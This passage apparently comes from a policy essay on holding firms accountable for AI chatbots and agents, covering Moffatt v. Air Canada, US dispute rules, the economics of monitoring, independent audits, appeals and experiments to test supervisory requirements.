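American supervisors have been asking banks similar questions, according to unnamed sources in the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They want to know what limits agents have, and how banks would trace an agent's decisions, if they can, and shut it down. Somebody also has to answer for the effects of a shutdown. Members of the Bank of England's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system.

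### The chatbot that misstated a fare

Courts consider the question when one person disputes one answer from an AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy required him to ask before travelling.

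Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another, and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

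A legal commentary on Mondaq warns against reading too much into the case, because the tribunal handles small claims in Canada and its decision doesn't bind American courts. The decision is still useful because the tribunal needed hardly any new law. It applied the usual tests of duty, reasonable care, a false statement, reliance and loss.

Those tests combine the two views of responsibility. The false statement, the reliance and the loss all concern a single output, while reasonable care mostly concerns the process that produced it. A company with a much better process than Air Canada's might therefore win its case even if it gave a customer the same wrong answer.

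A chatbot can also cause a legal problem without saying anything false. Suppose a bank's customer types "That transfer was not mine", and the chatbot replies but doesn't pass the message on. Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank to follow a set procedure once it receives a qualifying notice of an error, and the notice can be oral. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit, generally requires a written notice at a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A chat message may well not meet that requirement, and a customer who thinks the chatbot has opened a dispute could miss the deadline.

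A bank that measured only the accuracy of its chatbot's replies would never notice that the chatbot was failing to pass complaints to the disputes team. The bank could find this failure before release by typing in a few hundred complaints that should go to that team and counting how many reach it.

### Who pays for better controls

The best argument for process accountability, apart from speed, is that it gives firms a reason to invest in controls even when few victims complain. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, each costing a customer €50. A better monitor would halve the errors and cost €10,000 a day.

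| | Customers' daily loss | If the bank compensates everyone | If one customer in ten claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the monitor | €50,000 | €50,000 | €5,000 |
| With the monitor | €25,000 | €25,000 | €2,500 |
| Bank's saving before the cost of the monitor | | €25,000 | €2,500 |

The bank would buy the monitor to save money if every customer made a claim, but if only one in ten did, the monitor would cost four times what it saved the bank, although it would still be worth buying for society as a whole. A supervisor can require the monitor in either case. Process accountability also avoids scapegoating a reviewer who had three seconds per case.

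Even with the monitor, 500 customers a day would get a wrong answer. If the bank's only duty were to run a sound process, it would owe them nothing, and they would bear the remaining €25,000 between them. Each would learn that the bank had validated its system properly, but nobody would have reviewed their case.

The other weakness is that a supervisor may end up checking paperwork. The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act mostly did so when they assessed systemic risks. A bank could have a policy, a committee and a complete inventory of its models while its chatbot kept misstating the same deadline.

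A firm could reasonably bear both kinds of responsibility. It would compensate customers for wrong answers even if its process was good, and a supervisor would still judge that process when few customers complained. The main objection is the cost to firms, since a bank would pay for errors it couldn't reasonably have prevented and may have trouble insuring against them. American Banker cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The growth in lawsuits was presumably from a very low base.

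This combination works best for harms that can be measured in money. Air Canada's customer could show what he had lost, but a teenager who watched several hundred dieting videos can't easily show which recommendation hurt her, or what would have happened with a different feed.

### What outsiders can see

Process accountability depends on the quality of the evidence about the process, and outsiders find that evidence harder to collect for a chatbot than for a social media feed. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, explains that researchers can study a feed from outside, at least for public profiles, by recording what it shows, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversation. An outside auditor therefore has to persuade users to donate their conversations, which Belli describes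 as slow and difficult.

Outsiders can still question a chatbot from test accounts. As with feeds, this doesn't show what happens to real users, and it poorly reproduces a lonely person's three-month conversation with the chatbot.

Companies could give researchers access voluntarily, but they can also take it away. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying political ads on its platform. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

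Legislators could require independent audits. Belli considers the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 the most meaningful laws on testing AI so far, but says both depend mainly on what developers report about themselves. The developer chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour, runs the evaluation and publishes its safety framework, and no third party has to confirm any of it. He contrasts this with European food regulation, where the law defines what is safe and national authorities take their own samples.

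AI systems are harder to inspect than food. An inspector can test a sample of milk for bacteria and get much the same result as any other laboratory, but experts disagree about whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user was harmful, and the inspector would have to read private conversations to find such replies. A regulator could still take over part of the testing by writing the test cases itself and keeping them secret until the day of the test, so that a developer couldn't train its model to pass them.

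### Appeal as the missing review

An appeal gives someone harmed by a decision the expert review that the system acted too fast to allow. Speed is no longer a problem because the decision has already been made, and the volume is manageable because most people never appeal.

Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses 10,000 refund requests a day, 2,000 of them wrongly, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case. Checking every refusal beforehand would take about 278 people working six hours a day. If 400 of the wrongly refused customers and 100 of the correctly refused ones appeal, 14 people can handle the appeals.

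Relying on appeals misses the 1,600 customers who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. Some will have believed the chatbot and others will have given up. Appeals also overstate the error rate among refusals, because reviewers would uphold 80% of appeals although only 20% of refusals are wrong. To correct for this, the bank could have another 14 people check a random 500 of the refusals that nobody appealed. They would find about 84 errors, enough to show that most of the harm is among customers who don't appeal.

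A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. If the chatbot told one customer the wrong deadline, the bank can search its logs for others who asked the same question and write to them. The commentary on Mondaq lists this among the duties an organisation may face, depending on the circumstances. This search uses one complaint as evidence about the process, so it links the two kinds of responsibility better than a fine or a single refund does.

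For a later review to work, the customer has to know that a decision was made and that a person will look at it again. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse it and a record of what happened. The firm has to keep the conversation, the version of the model and the instructions it was running under, because the chatbot may give a different answer if asked the same question again.

Existing law covers responsibility for unreviewed decisions unevenly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the people who oversee a system rather than the people it injures. EU data protection law gives a right to human intervention for only some automated decisions, and a chatbot's bad advice may not count as a decision.

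Appeals work better for chatbots and account closures than for feeds. The fifteen-year-old has no single decision to contest, and she may not think anything is wrong. A platform could let her or a parent request a human review of a month of her recommendations, but it would still need to measure outcomes to find most of the teenagers in her position. In trading, the injured party is often another professional firm, which will usually have to accept a bad price.

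### Evidence that would decide it

Regulators base their case for judging the process mainly on the fact that people can't review everything, and on what firms have told them. That is a good reason to look for an alternative to reviewing outputs, but it doesn't show that judging the process reduces harm.

Supervisors could test it when they introduce a new validation requirement, by having half the banks, chosen at random, start a year before the rest. They would then put the same secret set of questions to every bank's chatbot, including disputes it should pass on to a person. To detect a fall in wrong answers from 5% to 3%, they would need about 1,500 answers from each group if the answers were independent. Answers from the same bank will resemble each other, so with 100 questions per bank and a correlation of 0.02, they would need about 45 banks in each group.

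A firm could test an appeals process by offering a random half of its customers a prominent route to a human reviewer. It should then have experts read a random sample of cases from both groups and add up the losses that nobody had repaired after, say, 90 days. This would be a better measure of success than the number of complaints, which should rise when complaining becomes easier. The firm should also check whether errors became rarer over time, which would show that it was learning from the appeals. For that comparison, it would need to offer the route across whole products or branches, because a fix to a shared chatbot benefits both groups of customers.

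If the banks with stricter validation gave no fewer wrong answers, supervisors would have reason to think the extra validation had produced only documents. If unrepaired losses stayed the same where appeals were easy, the people who most needed a review probably still weren't asking for one, and firms would have to seek them out.
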